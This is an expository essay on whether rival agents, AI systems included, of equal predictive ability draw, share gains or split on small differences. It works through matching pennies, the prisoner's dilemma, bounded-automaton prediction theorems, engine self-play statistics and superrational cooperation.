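# Rival agents of equal ability: stalemate, split gains, and when a small difference decides the outcome

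## The two claims and the games they are about

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do, such as poker, price wars, arms races and wage talks. Writers on such rivalries, recently including rivalries between AI systems, often rely on one or both of two claims about what happens when the rivals are evenly matched.

The equality claim is that if two rivals have the same predictive capacity, neither can beat the other, so they draw or share the gains. Predictive capacity is how well an agent can forecast a rival's next move, given its memory, computing power and model of the rival. The small-difference claim is that no two real agents are exactly equal, and that a small difference between them produces a clear winner. The two claims are consistent, but if the small-difference claim were true of every contest, the equality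 claim would describe a case that never occurs.

### Who makes the claims

The equality claim appeals to people who hope that a balance among AI systems will keep all of them in check. In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, David Brin, a science fiction writer trained as a physicist, proposed that society push AI systems to become separate individuals "of relatively equal competitive strength", each with a registered identity, and reward them for denouncing one another's misdeeds. His precedent is the way lawyers, companies and experts already police each other. His 2026 blog post *contemplating artificial intelligence* again calls for AI types diverse enough to hold each other accountable and prevent monoliths. Continuations' *A Dark Forest of ASIs* offers a grimmer version, in which an artificial superintelligence (ASI) bent on domination would expect the others to attack and perhaps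 destroy it, so something like mutually assured destruction would restrain them all.

Brin's claim requires roughly equal strength to be good enough, and the small-difference claim denies that it is. Whether it is good enough may depend on quantities that have little to do with strength. The central parameters in the models of *The polarity problem* are the time an attacker needs to develop an attack, the time a defender needs to develop a defence, and how far the defender lags behind. Whether a month's lag is large or small depends on the other two times.

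Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin argued the other side in *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* (2008), which studies a game between two programs. Each round, an "evader" produces a 0 or a 1 while a "predictor" guesses which. The predictor wins the round if it guesses right, and otherwise the evader wins. Hibbard argued that the agent with more computing resources wins, and called the game a "computational resources arms race". He saw variants of it in financial markets, warfare and politics, and worried that AI would give control to a small group of people. But his proof only covers an agent with a large enough advantage to simulate every possible opponent, not one with a small advantage.

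The essayist Gwern Branwen comes closer to the small-difference claim in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. He is answering Ramez Naam and others who doubt that smarter machines would change much, and he breaks their argument into steps. They reason that most tasks an intelligent agent faces belong to classes of problem whose difficulty rises steeply with size, so agents can solve only small instances, and the best agent solves instances only slightly larger than its rivals can. Solving a slightly larger instance then brings a slightly larger reward, and slightly larger rewards have small consequences in the long run. Branwen thinks every step is questionable or false, but the last two are the ones that bear on rivals.

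He challenges the link about rewards with examples of races won by a fraction of a second, shipping firms whose profit margins are so thin that a 1–2% saving is a major advantage, and winner-take-all markets. He challenges the link about the long run with examples of compound growth and of outcomes that depend on a long sequence of actions, each with a small chance of a blunder. These are good counterexamples, and they break the chain by showing that small advantages sometimes have large effects, but the small-difference claim is true only if small advantages always do.

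### Two small games

*Game Theory Basics I* (Nachbar, 2023) defines a game by its players, the strategies available to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of strategies. The payoffs represent whatever the player cares about. The theory allows for spiteful or generous players, but their payoffs are different, which makes it a different game.

In matching pennies, two players each turn a coin to heads or tails in secret and then reveal it. Even wins a penny from Odd if the coins match, and Odd wins a penny from Even if they do not. Even's payoff comes first in each cell:

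| | Odd: heads | Odd: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Even: heads** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **Even: tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

This is a zero-sum game, so whatever one player gains, the other loses. Hibbard's contest is matching pennies played repeatedly, with the predictor as Even.

A player who always shows heads, or follows any pattern the rival can detect, will lose. Nachbar illustrates this with an episode of *The Simpsons* in which Bart keeps playing rock in rock-paper-scissors and Lisa keeps playing paper. A player can avoid this with a mixed strategy, which chooses among moves at random with fixed probabilities. If Odd shows heads with probability q, Even's average payoff is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. At q = 0.6, Even can show heads every time and make an average of 0.2 pennies a round. At q = ½, Even's average payoff is zero whichever side Even shows. Even can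 get the same protection by showing heads with probability ½.

When both players mix evenly, neither gains by changing alone, so their strategies form an equilibrium. *Matching Pennies*, an entry in an online glossary of game theory, gives this as the game's only equilibrium, with an expected payoff of zero for each player. Zero is also the value of the game. In a zero-sum game, the value is the number V for which one player can guarantee an average payoff of V and the other −V, whatever the opponent does. V depends only on the payoff table, not on the players' talents.

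The prisoner's dilemma is a general-sum game, one in which both players can gain or lose together. Each chooses to cooperate or defect:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A does better by defecting either way, and so does B, so the only equilibrium is mutual defection, where each gets 1, even though each would get 3 if both cooperated. The exact numbers matter little. The textbook chapter *Some Classic Simultaneous-Move Games* uses 6, 4, 2 and 1 and reaches the same single equilibrium. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) starts from the prediction that machine-learning agents playing the game once will likewise fail to cooperate.

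In matching pennies, a player who correctly forecasts the rival's coin wins a penny. Forecasting gives no such advantage in a single prisoner's dilemma, because a player defects whether or not they know the other's move in advance. An account of rivalry based only on who predicts better therefore can't explain why both players in the prisoner's dilemma end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

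The players' aims can also change which kind of game they are playing. If A and B care only about the gap between their scores, each gets 0 when they choose alike, and when one defects alone, the defector gets 5 and the other gets −5. The game is now zero-sum, and the players have no reason to prefer scoring 3 each to scoring 1 each.

Either game becomes a repeated game when the same players meet again and can respond to what happened before. A discount factor δ between 0 and 1 measures a player's patience, or how much of a payoff's value remains after a delay of one round. A payoff of 3 is worth 3δ now if it comes next round and 3δ² if it comes the round after. Receiving 3 in every round forever, starting now, is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is 30 at δ = 0.9 and 6 at δ = 0.5. A patient player in the prisoner's dilemma therefore has a lot to lose by spoiling a cooperative relationship. Patience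 makes no difference in repeated matching pennies, because the value of every round is zero at any δ.

### Draws, deadlocks and settlements

People use "stalemate" for at least three different outcomes.

A draw is an outcome in which neither rival gains on the other. If two players toss their pennies fairly for a thousand rounds, each will, on average, end with as many pennies as they started with.

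A costly deadlock is one in which neither rival gives way and both lose by it. Two self-driving cars meet at a gap wide enough for one, each holds its course in the expectation that the other will yield, and they crash. (The standard model is the game of Chicken, and Oesterheld and colleagues mention autonomous vehicles as a place where it may arise.)

A settlement is an agreed or tacit division of gains that the rivals would lose by fighting. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) gives the example of a seller who can get $1.00 for a bag of rice on the open market and a buyer who would pay $2.00 there. They trade at $1.50, and each is 50 cents better off. The open market is their disagreement point, which is what each side gets if they don't reach a deal.

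"They draw or share the gains" covers draws and settlements but omits deadlock, and equal ability gives no reason to omit it. Matching pennies has no joint gain, so equals can only draw. In the prisoner's dilemma, equals may both score 3 points a round or both score 1. The deterrence that Continuations describes is a kind of settlement maintained by the threat of a ruinous deadlock. Equal strength makes that threat believable, but a rival can still misjudge it.

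### What it means for a small difference to decide

"Decides" is just as vague. It may mean that the slightly better agent earns a slightly higher average payoff, finishes ahead in a long series, or ends with everything. Branwen gives examples of all three. The shipping firm with lower costs earns a better margin, the chess player with slightly better moves comes out ahead over a whole game, and the leading firm in a winner-take-all market gets the whole market.

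A variant of matching pennies shows how these meanings differ. Suppose an outside sponsor pays one penny to the winner of each round and nothing to the loser. Changing the payoffs from +1 and −1 to 1 and 0 does not change either player's preferences between strategies. If Even has learned enough about Odd's habits to win 51 rounds in 100, Even has an edge, meaning a small advantage in a single round. After 10,000 rounds, Even can expect about 5,100 pennies and Odd about 4,900. Even's average is higher, and the longer they play, the more likely Even is to be ahead. But Odd's share of all the money paid out is still about 49%, whether they play 10,000 rounds or a million.

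Further play under these rules will never give Even the whole sum, but two changes to the rules could. The sponsor could hold back all the pennies until the end and give them to whoever has won more rounds, so that an edge of one round in a hundred could win them all. Or the game could include feedback, so that the result of one round changes the players' capability in the next. Hibbard's software experiments include feedback, since a program's memory grows when it wins and shrinks when it loses, and one program usually ends up with all the memory. His experiments are good evidence about contests with feedback, but much weaker evidence about contests without it.

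### Equal ability, unequal position

Two copies of the same program are as equal in capability as agents can be. They may still differ in role, knowledge, patience or order of moves, and any of these differences can let one of them win.

Matching pennies with one changed payoff shows how. Suppose Even collects two pennies instead of one when both coins show heads, and the other payoffs stay the same. If Even shows heads with probability 2/5, its average payoff is 0.2 pennies a round whichever coin Odd shows. Against heads it is 2 × 2/5 − 3/5, and against tails it is 3/5 − 2/5. Odd can hold its average loss to 0.2 a round by also showing heads with probability 2/5, but it can do no better. If identical programs play the two seats, the one in Even's seat wins steadily. Its advantage of 0.2 a round is ten times the 0.02 a player averages in the ordinary game by winning 51 rounds in 100.

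Chess has a milder bias of this sort. For *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues had DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero play itself, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. White, which moves first, scored 51.8% over 10,000 games at one second a move and 50.8% over 1,000 games at one minute a move. Draws were more common with the longer thinking time, which fits the widespread belief that perfect play ends in a draw. The rules made more difference than the thinking time. In a variant called Torpedo, where pawns may advance two squares from anywhere on the board, White scored 56.8% at the fast setting and 54.0% at the slow one.

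Small advantages like these are easy to overstate. *Fairer Chess* (2021) reports that 98% of AlphaZero's one-minute games were draws and that White won 86% of the rest. It gives the number of games as 10,000, but Tomašev and colleagues report 1,000, and if the lower figure is right, the 86% is based on only about twenty games. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) estimates White's expected score at 53.4%, 53.0% and 51.8% for another chess program, Stockfish, at strength settings of 1320, 2000 and 2500. Those estimates assume that draws were equally common in two separate sets of games, and at the two higher settings the data are also consistent with no advantage.

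Differences in information can matter far more. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had copies of the same language model bargain with each other as buyer and seller. When both sides knew both price limits, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the gains almost evenly, with 0.52 going to the buyer and 0.48 to the seller. When the buyer knew only the range in which the seller's limit lay, the buyer took 0.70 and the seller 0.29. Theory predicts that the better-informed side should gain more, but the less-informed side did, whether it was buying or selling, with all five models tested. The informed agents' offers drifted towards the ambitious offers of the uninformed ones.

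Role alone can change how an agent behaves. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, GLM 5.1 closed every feasible deal as a buyer but only 90.2% as a seller. Models also kept more of the gains when selling, apparently in part because they walked away from offers they would have accepted as buyers.

Patience is harder to determine because an agent may bargain as if it were more or less patient than it is. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) separates the discount factor that applies to a buyer's payoff from the one the prompt tells the buyer to act on. When the real factor was 0.9, some models did better if the prompt understated their patience. Depending on the model, the improvement came from more agreements, better terms or shorter bargaining. The comparison uses whichever prompted value turned out best, so it can never show a loss and probably overstates the gains.

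Chess organisers deal with the first-move advantage by giving each player White equally often. Similarly, if the two copies swap seats every round in the lopsided version of matching pennies, each can again expect to break even. Swapping seats doesn't remove a difference in knowledge or patience that stays with the agent, so a fair test of the equality claim has to use agents with equal knowledge and patience as well as the same program.

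## Two predictors of equal capacity, and what it takes to out-predict a rival

When the players have equal positions and equal knowledge, a contest like matching pennies depends on prediction. Even wins by forecasting Odd's coin and copying it, and Odd wins by forecasting Even's coin and showing the other side. Only one player can win each round, so two equally able players can't both forecast well.

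### Why two programs cannot predict each other

Suppose both players are deterministic programs, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same move, and each always forecasts the other correctly. If Odd is going to show heads, Even forecasts this and shows heads too. But Odd forecasts Even's heads and shows tails, which contradicts the starting assumption. Starting from tails leads to a contradiction in the same way, so at least one of the forecasts must be wrong in every round.

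If both players act on their forecasts, exactly one forecast is right: Even's if the coins match, Odd's if they differ. Their rates of correct forecasts therefore add up to 100%, so two players who forecast each other equally well are each right half the time, which is no better than guessing.

The same conflict appears if the programs try to forecast by simulation. Suppose Even runs a copy of Odd's program to see what it will do. If Odd's program works by running a copy of Even's, that copy has to run a copy of Odd's, and so on, and none of them ever produces a move. A time limit ends the regress, but it doesn't help both players. Even needs more steps than Odd to run Odd's program to the end and act on the result, and Odd would need more steps than Even to do the same. Both can't be true, so at least one must stop its simulation early and guess. A program can sometimes forecast another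 without running it, for example when the rival always shows heads, but the conflict doesn't depend on how the programs make their forecasts.

The physicist David Wolpert proved a general version of this in *Physical Limits of Inference* (2008) for any device that draws conclusions, not only computers. In his framework, a device has a setup, which determines the question it is answering, and a yes-or-no conclusion. The device infers a yes-or-no fact if one setup guarantees that its conclusion agrees with the fact and another guarantees that it disagrees. (The second setup amounts to asking whether the fact is false.) Two devices are distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. Wolpert proved that two distinguishable devices cannot each infer the other's conclusion.

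The proof has the same structure as matching pennies. Suppose device A is in the setup that makes its conclusion agree with B's, and B is in the setup that makes its conclusion the opposite of A's. Both setups can occur at once because the devices are distinguishable, but then A's conclusion would have to be the opposite of itself, which is impossible.

The theorem allows one device to infer the other, so it gives no reason to expect a draw. It also doesn't apply when the setups are linked. If two copies of one program play a prisoner's dilemma with the same inputs, each can predict the other perfectly by assuming that the other will make the same choice.

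### What a fair coin secures

A player who can't out-predict its opponent can make itself unpredictable by choosing at random. Hibbard points out that a player whose choices are truly random, with both moves equally likely, wins half the rounds on average whatever the opponent does. If Even tosses a fair coin each round, Odd gains nothing from reading Even's program or having unlimited computing power, as long as the toss is independent of everything Odd can observe before moving.

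Equal forecasters can hold each other to a draw in matching pennies, but equal ability isn't necessary, because a very bad forecaster can draw on average with a very good one by tossing a coin. The coin-tosser also does no better than a draw against a weak forecaster. To exploit a rival who favours heads, a player must stop choosing heads and tails with equal probability, which gives the rival a pattern to forecast in turn.

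Randomising secures a draw only if the value of the game is zero. In the lopsided version of matching pennies, Odd loses on average even with its best mix.

Programs rarely have a source of true randomness and usually rely on a pseudo-random generator. The generator applies a fixed rule to a short starting number, called a seed, to produce a sequence that looks patternless. Anyone who knows the rule and the seed can reproduce the sequence. A rival who knows neither might still work them out, given enough computing power.

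### Hibbard's universal predictor

Hibbard's evader and predictor are deterministic programs, and each takes only the other's past moves as input. The predictor "learns to predict" the evader if, from some round on, all its guesses are right, and the evader "learns to evade" the predictor if, from some round on, all those guesses are wrong.

Any increasing computable function f(n) can serve as a time limit, which an agent meets if, from some round on, it computes its nth move in fewer than f(n) steps. Hibbard's Proposition 1 states that, for each such limit, one predictor learns to predict every evader that meets it, and one evader learns to evade every predictor that meets it.

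The predictor isn't given the evader's program, so it tests candidates. Before round n + 1, it runs every possible evader program up to n symbols long on the record of its own past guesses, allowing each program up to f(n + 1) steps. It then picks the first program, in a fixed order, whose output matches the evader's moves so far, and guesses that program's next move.

The evader's real program joins the list once n is large enough, and it stays there because its output always matches. The finitely many programs before it may guess wrong, but each wrong guess eliminates the program that made it, so the mistakes eventually stop. Flipping every output of this predictor turns it into the universal evader.

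In round 101, the predictor has to run every binary program up to 100 bits long, about 2.5 × 10³⁰ programs. If the time limit is f(n) = 2ⁿ, then once n passes 400, a single program is allowed to run for more than 10¹²⁰ steps. Hibbard cites the physicist Seth Lloyd, who estimated that the universe has performed at most 10¹²⁰ elementary operations. Hibbard says that a closely related predictor, for sequences that don't react to the guesses, would need too much computing time to exist in our universe.

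At least one of the universal predictor and the universal evader must exceed the limit f that it imposes on its opponents. If both worked within f, then from some round on the predictor would always be right about the evader and also always be wrong about it. The proof does not show how small an advantage would be enough.

### Counting states

Game theorists have an answer for a simpler kind of program, the finite automaton, which has a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies a move, and the next state depends on the current state and the rival's last move. A one-state machine makes the same move forever. A machine with n states can play any sequence of n moves in a loop, or react to its rival in more complicated ways.

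Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, analysed a game in which one player chooses a machine with n states, the other chooses one with m states, and the two machines play a zero-sum game forever. The payoff is the average per round. Each player may pick a machine at random, in which case the rival knows the odds but not which machine was picked. Ben-Porath limits the complexity of the machines but not how sophisticated the players can be in choosing them.

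In matching pennies, a player averages 0 pennies a round if the rival can't predict its moves, and −1 if the rival predicts every move. How many states does the larger machine need to reduce the smaller machine's average from 0 to −1?

A player who knows the rival's machine needs no more states than the rival has to out-predict it. Ben-Porath shows that for any n-state machine there is another n-state machine that moves through its states in step with it and makes the best reply every round. Equal size therefore doesn't protect a player whose program is fixed and public. This is why choosing a machine at random matters so much. Without that random choice, Ben-Porath notes, a zero-sum game of this kind typically has no equilibrium.

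If the rival's machine is unknown, the larger machine has to identify it first. Ben-Porath constructs a machine that compares the rival's moves with those of every possible n-state machine until it identifies the rival, then switches to the reply to that machine. His construction needs at most n times as many states as there are n-state machines. In matching pennies, that limit is n × 2ⁿ × n²ⁿ, or 128 states for n = 2 and 17,496 for n = 3. Makarov (2020), in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, found a much smaller machine for this game that beats every n-state machine in all but finitely many rounds. Its number of states is 2ⁿ times a polynomial in n. Makarov also proved that no machine with many fewer than 2ⁿ states can do this.

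Ben-Porath's main theorem considers a game between a machine with n states and another with Q(n) states, where Q(n) is at least n. If ln Q(n)/n tends to 0 as n grows, the value of the game tends to the value of a single round, which is zero in matching pennies. Any polynomial meets this condition, so a machine with n² or even n¹⁰ states has no advantage in the limit over one with n.

Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, found the exact threshold for near-perfect prediction. If the smaller machine has n states and the larger has m, the larger can predict the smaller whatever the payoffs are if and only if the lower limit of (log m)/n, as n grows, is at least the logarithm of the number of moves open to the player with fewer moves. Each player in matching pennies has two moves, so the threshold is about 2ⁿ states. The smaller machine's results change gradually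 near this threshold. It does as badly as if it showed its coin in advance when the larger machine has 2.001ⁿ states, and only slightly better when the larger machine has 1.999ⁿ.

### Why choosing a program at random works

The smaller player defends itself by tossing a fair coin n times and building an n-state machine that plays the results in order, over and over, regardless of what the rival does.

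The larger machine starts each pass through the list in one of its m states. The smaller machine's tosses were made independently of the larger machine's rule, so from any given starting state, the number of rounds the larger machine wins in the pass is distributed like the number of heads in n fair tosses. Winning far more than half the rounds becomes exponentially unlikely as n grows. The larger machine could still do well if it could reach a state that happened to suit this particular list, but probably none of its states does unless m is exponentially large.

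Hellman and Peretz (2020), in *A Survey on Entropy and Economic Behaviour*, explain the difficulty with the example of an exam. It has thirty questions with four options each, and the teacher reads out all the correct answers just before it begins. A student who can produce only four different answer sheets can guarantee a quarter of the marks by having one sheet of all a's, one of all b's and so on, and handing in whichever fits best. Having somewhat more sheets hardly helps, and to do much better the student needs a number of sheets that grows exponentially with the number of questions.

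They also report a result of Neyman's that limits how much the larger machine can gain against the looping list. In matching pennies it becomes

1 − H(w) ≤ log₂ m / n,

where w is the share of rounds the larger machine wins and H(w) = −w log₂ w − (1 − w) log₂(1 − w). H is the entropy of a coin that comes up heads with probability w, or the uncertainty about each toss measured in bits. It is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a coin that always lands the same way. The formula gives these minimum sizes for the larger machine when the smaller one has 1,000 states:

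| Share of rounds won | Minimum log₂ m / n | Minimum m for n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.029 | about 560 million |
| 75% | 0.189 | about 10⁵⁷ |
| 90% | 0.531 | about 10¹⁶⁰ |
| 100% | 1 | about 10³⁰¹ |

The formula does not rule out smaller edges at this size. For a 55% share, it gives a minimum of about 150 states, which is fewer than the smaller machine has, but it doesn't show that a 150-state machine could win 55% of rounds against the best defence. Ben-Porath's theorem describes the limit as the machines grow, and the edge the formula allows shrinks slowly towards it. If the larger machine has n² states, the formula allows it to win up to 58.3% of rounds when n is 1,000 and 50.4% when n is a million.

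A large enough machine can do nearly as well against the looping list as the formula allows, and Hellman and Peretz cite a proof that it needs only about five passes through the list to start doing so. A smaller machine that reacts to its rival might defend itself better than one that loops. How much better is unknown, because the value of the game is an open problem when the larger machine has eᶜⁿ states for an arbitrary small constant c.

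On an ordinary computer, needing exponentially more states is less demanding than it sounds. A computer with b bits of writable memory can be in 2ᵇ states, so 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states take only 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, which is enough to store the whole list of 1,000 tosses and play it back. The smaller machine's list is built in and isn't included in the state count, so the machine needs only about ten bits of memory to track its position in the list.

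A list of 1,000 random moves is therefore a poor defence against any real computer, and the theorem is useful only when the list is too long for the rival to record. A machine with a million states needs 20 bits of memory to keep its place in a list of a million tosses. A rival with twice that memory has about a trillion states, but its 40 bits can hold very little of the list, so it can win at most 50.4% of the time.

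### Limits on how far back a player remembers

A player may also have bounded recall, meaning that with recall n it can base its next move only on the last n rounds. Ben-Porath reports that Ehud Lehrer reached a similar result for this case in 1988. When one player has recall n and the other has recall Q(n) ≥ n, the value again tends to that of a single round as n grows, if ln Q(n)/n tends to 0.

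The two limits differ in kind. An automaton can use a state to remember one old fact while forgetting everything since. But a player with a recall of 100 rounds has no record of the first round once round 102 begins, unless its later moves preserve a trace of it.

A player who remembers only their own last 20 moves can still follow a rule that runs through 2²⁰ moves, about a million, before repeating. A rival who remembers a few hundred rounds has almost certainly never seen the current run of 20 moves before, and if the player chose the rule at random, the rival can't tell what comes next. Peretz (2012), in *The strategic value of recall*, improved on Lehrer's result with an explicit formula for the value in the limit, based on the single-round game, the number of rounds and how far back each player remembers.

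### A rival with no limits

*Repeated Games with Bounded Entropy* (Neyman and Okada, 2000) describes a game of T rounds in which only one player's memory is limited. That player is restricted to machines with c states, while the other can use any strategy. If (c log c)/T tends to 0, the restricted player's average payoff tends to what it would get if it had to announce every move in advance.

This is because c-state machines can carry out only a finite number of different strategies, and picking one at random creates at most a constant times c log c bits of uncertainty. A fair coin tossed in each of T rounds would create T bits. If T is much larger than c log c, there is so little uncertainty per round that an unlimited rival can forecast almost every move. With 1,000 states and logarithms to base 2, c log c is about 10,000, so the machine would be predictable in a game of many millions of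 rounds. Neyman and Spencer mention a conjecture that the restricted player loses nothing in games much shorter than c log c.

Neyman and Okada call the uncertainty that a strategy can create about the course of play its strategic entropy. They prove that the long-run value for a player limited to an average of γ bits of strategic entropy per round, against an unlimited rival, can be found in two steps. The first step finds the best payoff the player can guarantee in a single round using a mix with entropy of at most γ. The second allows the player to spread its entropy unevenly over the rounds, which can only improve the payoff.

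In matching pennies this comes to γ − 1 pennies a round. A player with 0.9 bits per round can limit its loss to 0.1 pennies a round by tossing a fair coin in nine rounds out of ten and losing the tenth. If it used the same slightly predictable mix every round instead, it would have to show one side about 68% of the time and would lose about 0.37 pennies a round. So even against a perfect forecaster, a player slightly short of randomness loses little if it uses its randomness well.

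### What happens when programs actually play

These theorems all assume that both players use their machines as well as possible. Real programs usually fall well short of that, so a smaller program with a better model of its rival can beat a larger one.

In the 1950s, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories each built a machine to play matching pennies against their colleagues. People who try to play randomly tend to fall into patterns, which both machines looked for. Hagelbarger's machine, the Sequence Extrapolating Robot (SEER), sorted the recent history into eight situations according to whether it had won each of the last two plays and whether it had repeated its move between them. For each situation it kept a counter from −3 to +3 that tracked whether repeating or switching its move would have won, and a record of whether it had won the last two times it was in that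 situation. It followed the counter if it had been winning in that situation and otherwise moved at random.

Shannon's "mind-reading machine" used about half as many relays as Hagelbarger's. It sorted the history into the same eight situations, but from the opponent's side, and stored only what the opponent had done the last two times in each. If the opponent had done the same thing both times, the machine predicted it would do so again. Otherwise it guessed at random. Hagelbarger wrote that when the two machines played several thousand games against each other, the smaller one won by about 55 to 45.

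Breazu, Volovici and colleagues (2020), in *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines*, rebuilt both machines in software and ran ten games of 200 plays. Shannon's design won by 112.8 to 87.2 on average and was ahead at the end of every game, though SEER, Hagelbarger's machine, was ahead after 50 plays in three of them. Ten games is a small sample, but Shannon's design won 1,128 of the 2,000 plays, and a fair coin would almost never give so uneven a split. Hagelbarger credited the "agility" of Shannon's smaller machine. SEER may have lost because its counters take longer to reverse when the opponent changes its habits.

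The smaller of the two historical machines beat the larger, but more memory did help a third program, which Breazu and colleagues wrote. It keeps the entire history of the game, finds the longest recent pattern that has occurred before, and predicts that the opponent will repeat the move that followed it. The program beat SEER by 112.6 to 87.4 and Shannon's machine by 113.7 to 86.3. A program that tossed a fair coin would have averaged 100 to 100 against each of the three.

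In *Games between Programs* (2026), Wolfram played every possible small program against every other. The programs were mostly deterministic finite automata, of which there are 22 distinct machines with two states and 956 with three. When the two-state machines played matching pennies against each other, the best averaged 0.151 pennies a round. The best three-state machine averaged 0.593 against the same 22 opponents. The best four-state machine eventually won every round against 16 of them. A ten-state machine, found by trial and error, eventually won every round against all 22, and averaged 0.603 against the three-state machines.

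Larger machines can win here, and one extra state makes a big difference. But one extra state makes a two-state machine 50% larger, and the exponential threshold at this size is only 2² = 4. Ben-Porath's theorem concerns large n.

The scores also come from the best of many machines, selected for how well they did against these same opponents. A typical three-state machine has no advantage over a typical two-state one, because the extra state allows worse programs as well as better ones. Every three-state machine has a mirror image that makes the opposite move each time, and the mirror image's average score against the full set of two-state machines is exactly the negative of the original's. A machine that averages +0.593 therefore has a mirror image that averages −0.593, and the average over all three-state machines is zero.

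Wolfram found no strong relationship between how well three-state machines did and how complicated their behaviour was. He also let two four-state machines of identical design take turns mutating, with each keeping any change that didn't reduce its payoff. The lead changed hands between them, so the result was a draw only when averaged over a long enough period.

An agent can also model its rival better by taking account of the rival's model of the agent. Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs and aims to others theory of mind. In simulations, an agent without theory of mind responds only to what the rival does. A first-order agent considers what the rival believes and wants, and a second-order agent also considers that the rival may be doing the same to it. In *How Much Does it Help to Know What She Knows you Know?*, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij tested how much each further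 order helped such agents in four competitive games. In later simulations, reported in *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (2014), they had agents trade with each other. First-order agents made better trades, and second-order agents did better still, but the returns diminished above the second order. Trading offers joint gains, so this is weaker evidence about pure contests, although the researchers say the findings agree with those from more abstract settings.

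Matching pennies suggests one reason why the benefit of thinking further ahead should level off. Suppose Odd habitually shows heads. An Even who expects this shows heads, an Odd who expects that shows tails, and an Even who expects that shows tails too. An Odd who thinks one step further shows heads again, like the habitual Odd, and loses to the first Even. The answers repeat this soon because each player has only two choices. A player who thinks one step further than the rival wins the round, but one who thinks further than that may not.

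### What equal predictive capacity can mean

Predictive capacity could measure results or resources. If it means the share of correct forecasts that two players make about each other, then equal capacity guarantees a draw in matching pennies, but only because the claim is circular, since equal capacity then means winning equally often.

If equal capacity means equal memory and computing power, the claim is informative but needs a condition. Two machines of the same size may get very different scores, as most pairs of specialised programs would. Equal size ensures only that neither player's best plan is better than the other's. In matching pennies, any machine built to play Even can play Odd by making the opposite moves. So if two players are limited to machines with the same number of states, and both randomise optimally over those machines, each averages exactly zero.

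Whether a gap in resources matters depends on how much unpredictability the weaker player has and how much of it the stronger player can remove. For example, the weaker player might rely on a good pseudo-random generator with a 64-bit seed, which has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values. Suppose the rival knows the generator's rule but has no better method than trying seeds one by one. If it can test a thousandth of them during the game, it has one chance in a thousand of finding the seed and winning every round from then on. Having 10% more computing power raises that only to 1.1 chances in a thousand. To be certain of winning, the rival must be able to test all the seeds, which takes a thousand times its original computing power.

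The gap would matter far more if the weaker player had used an obvious seed, such as the date, or let its program leak. Then a rival of equal size, or even a smaller one, could predict every move. No forecaster, however large, can gain an edge in matching pennies over a player that draws fresh random bits each round and keeps them hidden. In the prisoner's dilemma, this secrecy can hurt a player, because it may do better if its rival can forecast that it will cooperate.

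## How equals recognise each other and cooperate

Two equally able players can still defect against each other in a single prisoner's dilemma. Their similarity helps them only if it links their choices, so that a player who is about to defect has reason to expect the rival to defect too. Several methods can create this link, and they differ in how much the players must know about each other.

### Reasoning alike

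In *Metamagical Themas* (1985), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that reasoning alone can link the players' choices. If the prisoner's dilemma has a logical answer, every ideal reasoner will reach it, just as two schoolchildren who correctly divide 507 by 13 both get 39. Such players will either all cooperate or all defect, and each of them prefers that all cooperate. Hofstadter called players superrational if they reason this way, expect the others to do so, and expect the others to share that expectation.

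He tested the idea on twenty friends. Each sent him a single choice, C (cooperate) or D (defect), which applied against all nineteen others, with the payoffs given earlier counted in dollars. Universal cooperation would have paid everyone $57 and universal defection $19. Fourteen defected and got $43 each, and six cooperated and got $15 each. Even some of the six hadn't followed his argument. One tossed a coin, and another didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector.

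Sidney Nagel, one of the defectors, objected that his choice couldn't affect anyone else's. Hofstadter agrees, but he treats the choice as evidence of what similar people will do. They disagree about whether a player should act on such evidence. Even a player who does should cooperate only if the rival is very similar. Suppose the rival makes the same choice with probability r, whichever choice that is. Cooperating pays 3r on average and defecting pays r + 5(1 − r), so cooperating is better only if r is above 5/7, or about 71%. Among the twenty friends, the probability that two picked at random had made the same choice was only 56%.

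The argument is also sensitive to small doubts. Bob Wolf, another of the friends, proposed a game in which twenty people each have a button. Anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. Holding back is worth the risk only if the chance that all nineteen others hold back is above 10%, which means each of them must be at least 89% likely to do so. A player who wavers slightly will suspect that the others are wavering too, which is a reason to waver more. Hofstadter called this "reverberant doubt" and suspected that sharp logicians would succumb to it sooner than slower thinkers, in which case a group of more able equals could do worse than a group of less able ones.

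Identical reasoning doesn't help when the players need to act differently. In Douglas Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma, one of twenty people wins a billion dollars if that person is the only one to send a telegram. If all twenty reach the same definite decision, nobody wins, but if each sends a telegram with probability 1/20, someone wins about 38% of the time.

The AI safety researcher Abram Demski notes that Hofstadter worked from examples like these and never published a full theory. This leaves open how his reasoning applies to real rivals, who are usually similar but not identical.

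### Recognition signals

Players who can't rely on shared reasoning can look for a sign that the rival is of their own kind. The economist Arthur Robson studied such signs in *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990), whose subtitle mentions a "secret handshake". Suppose a population is stuck in an equilibrium that leaves everyone worse off than another would. A mutant appears that can send a signal at no loss to itself. It plays the better equilibrium with anyone who also sends the signal and the old one with everyone else. The mutant does as well as its neighbours against non-signallers and better against its own kind, so it spreads.

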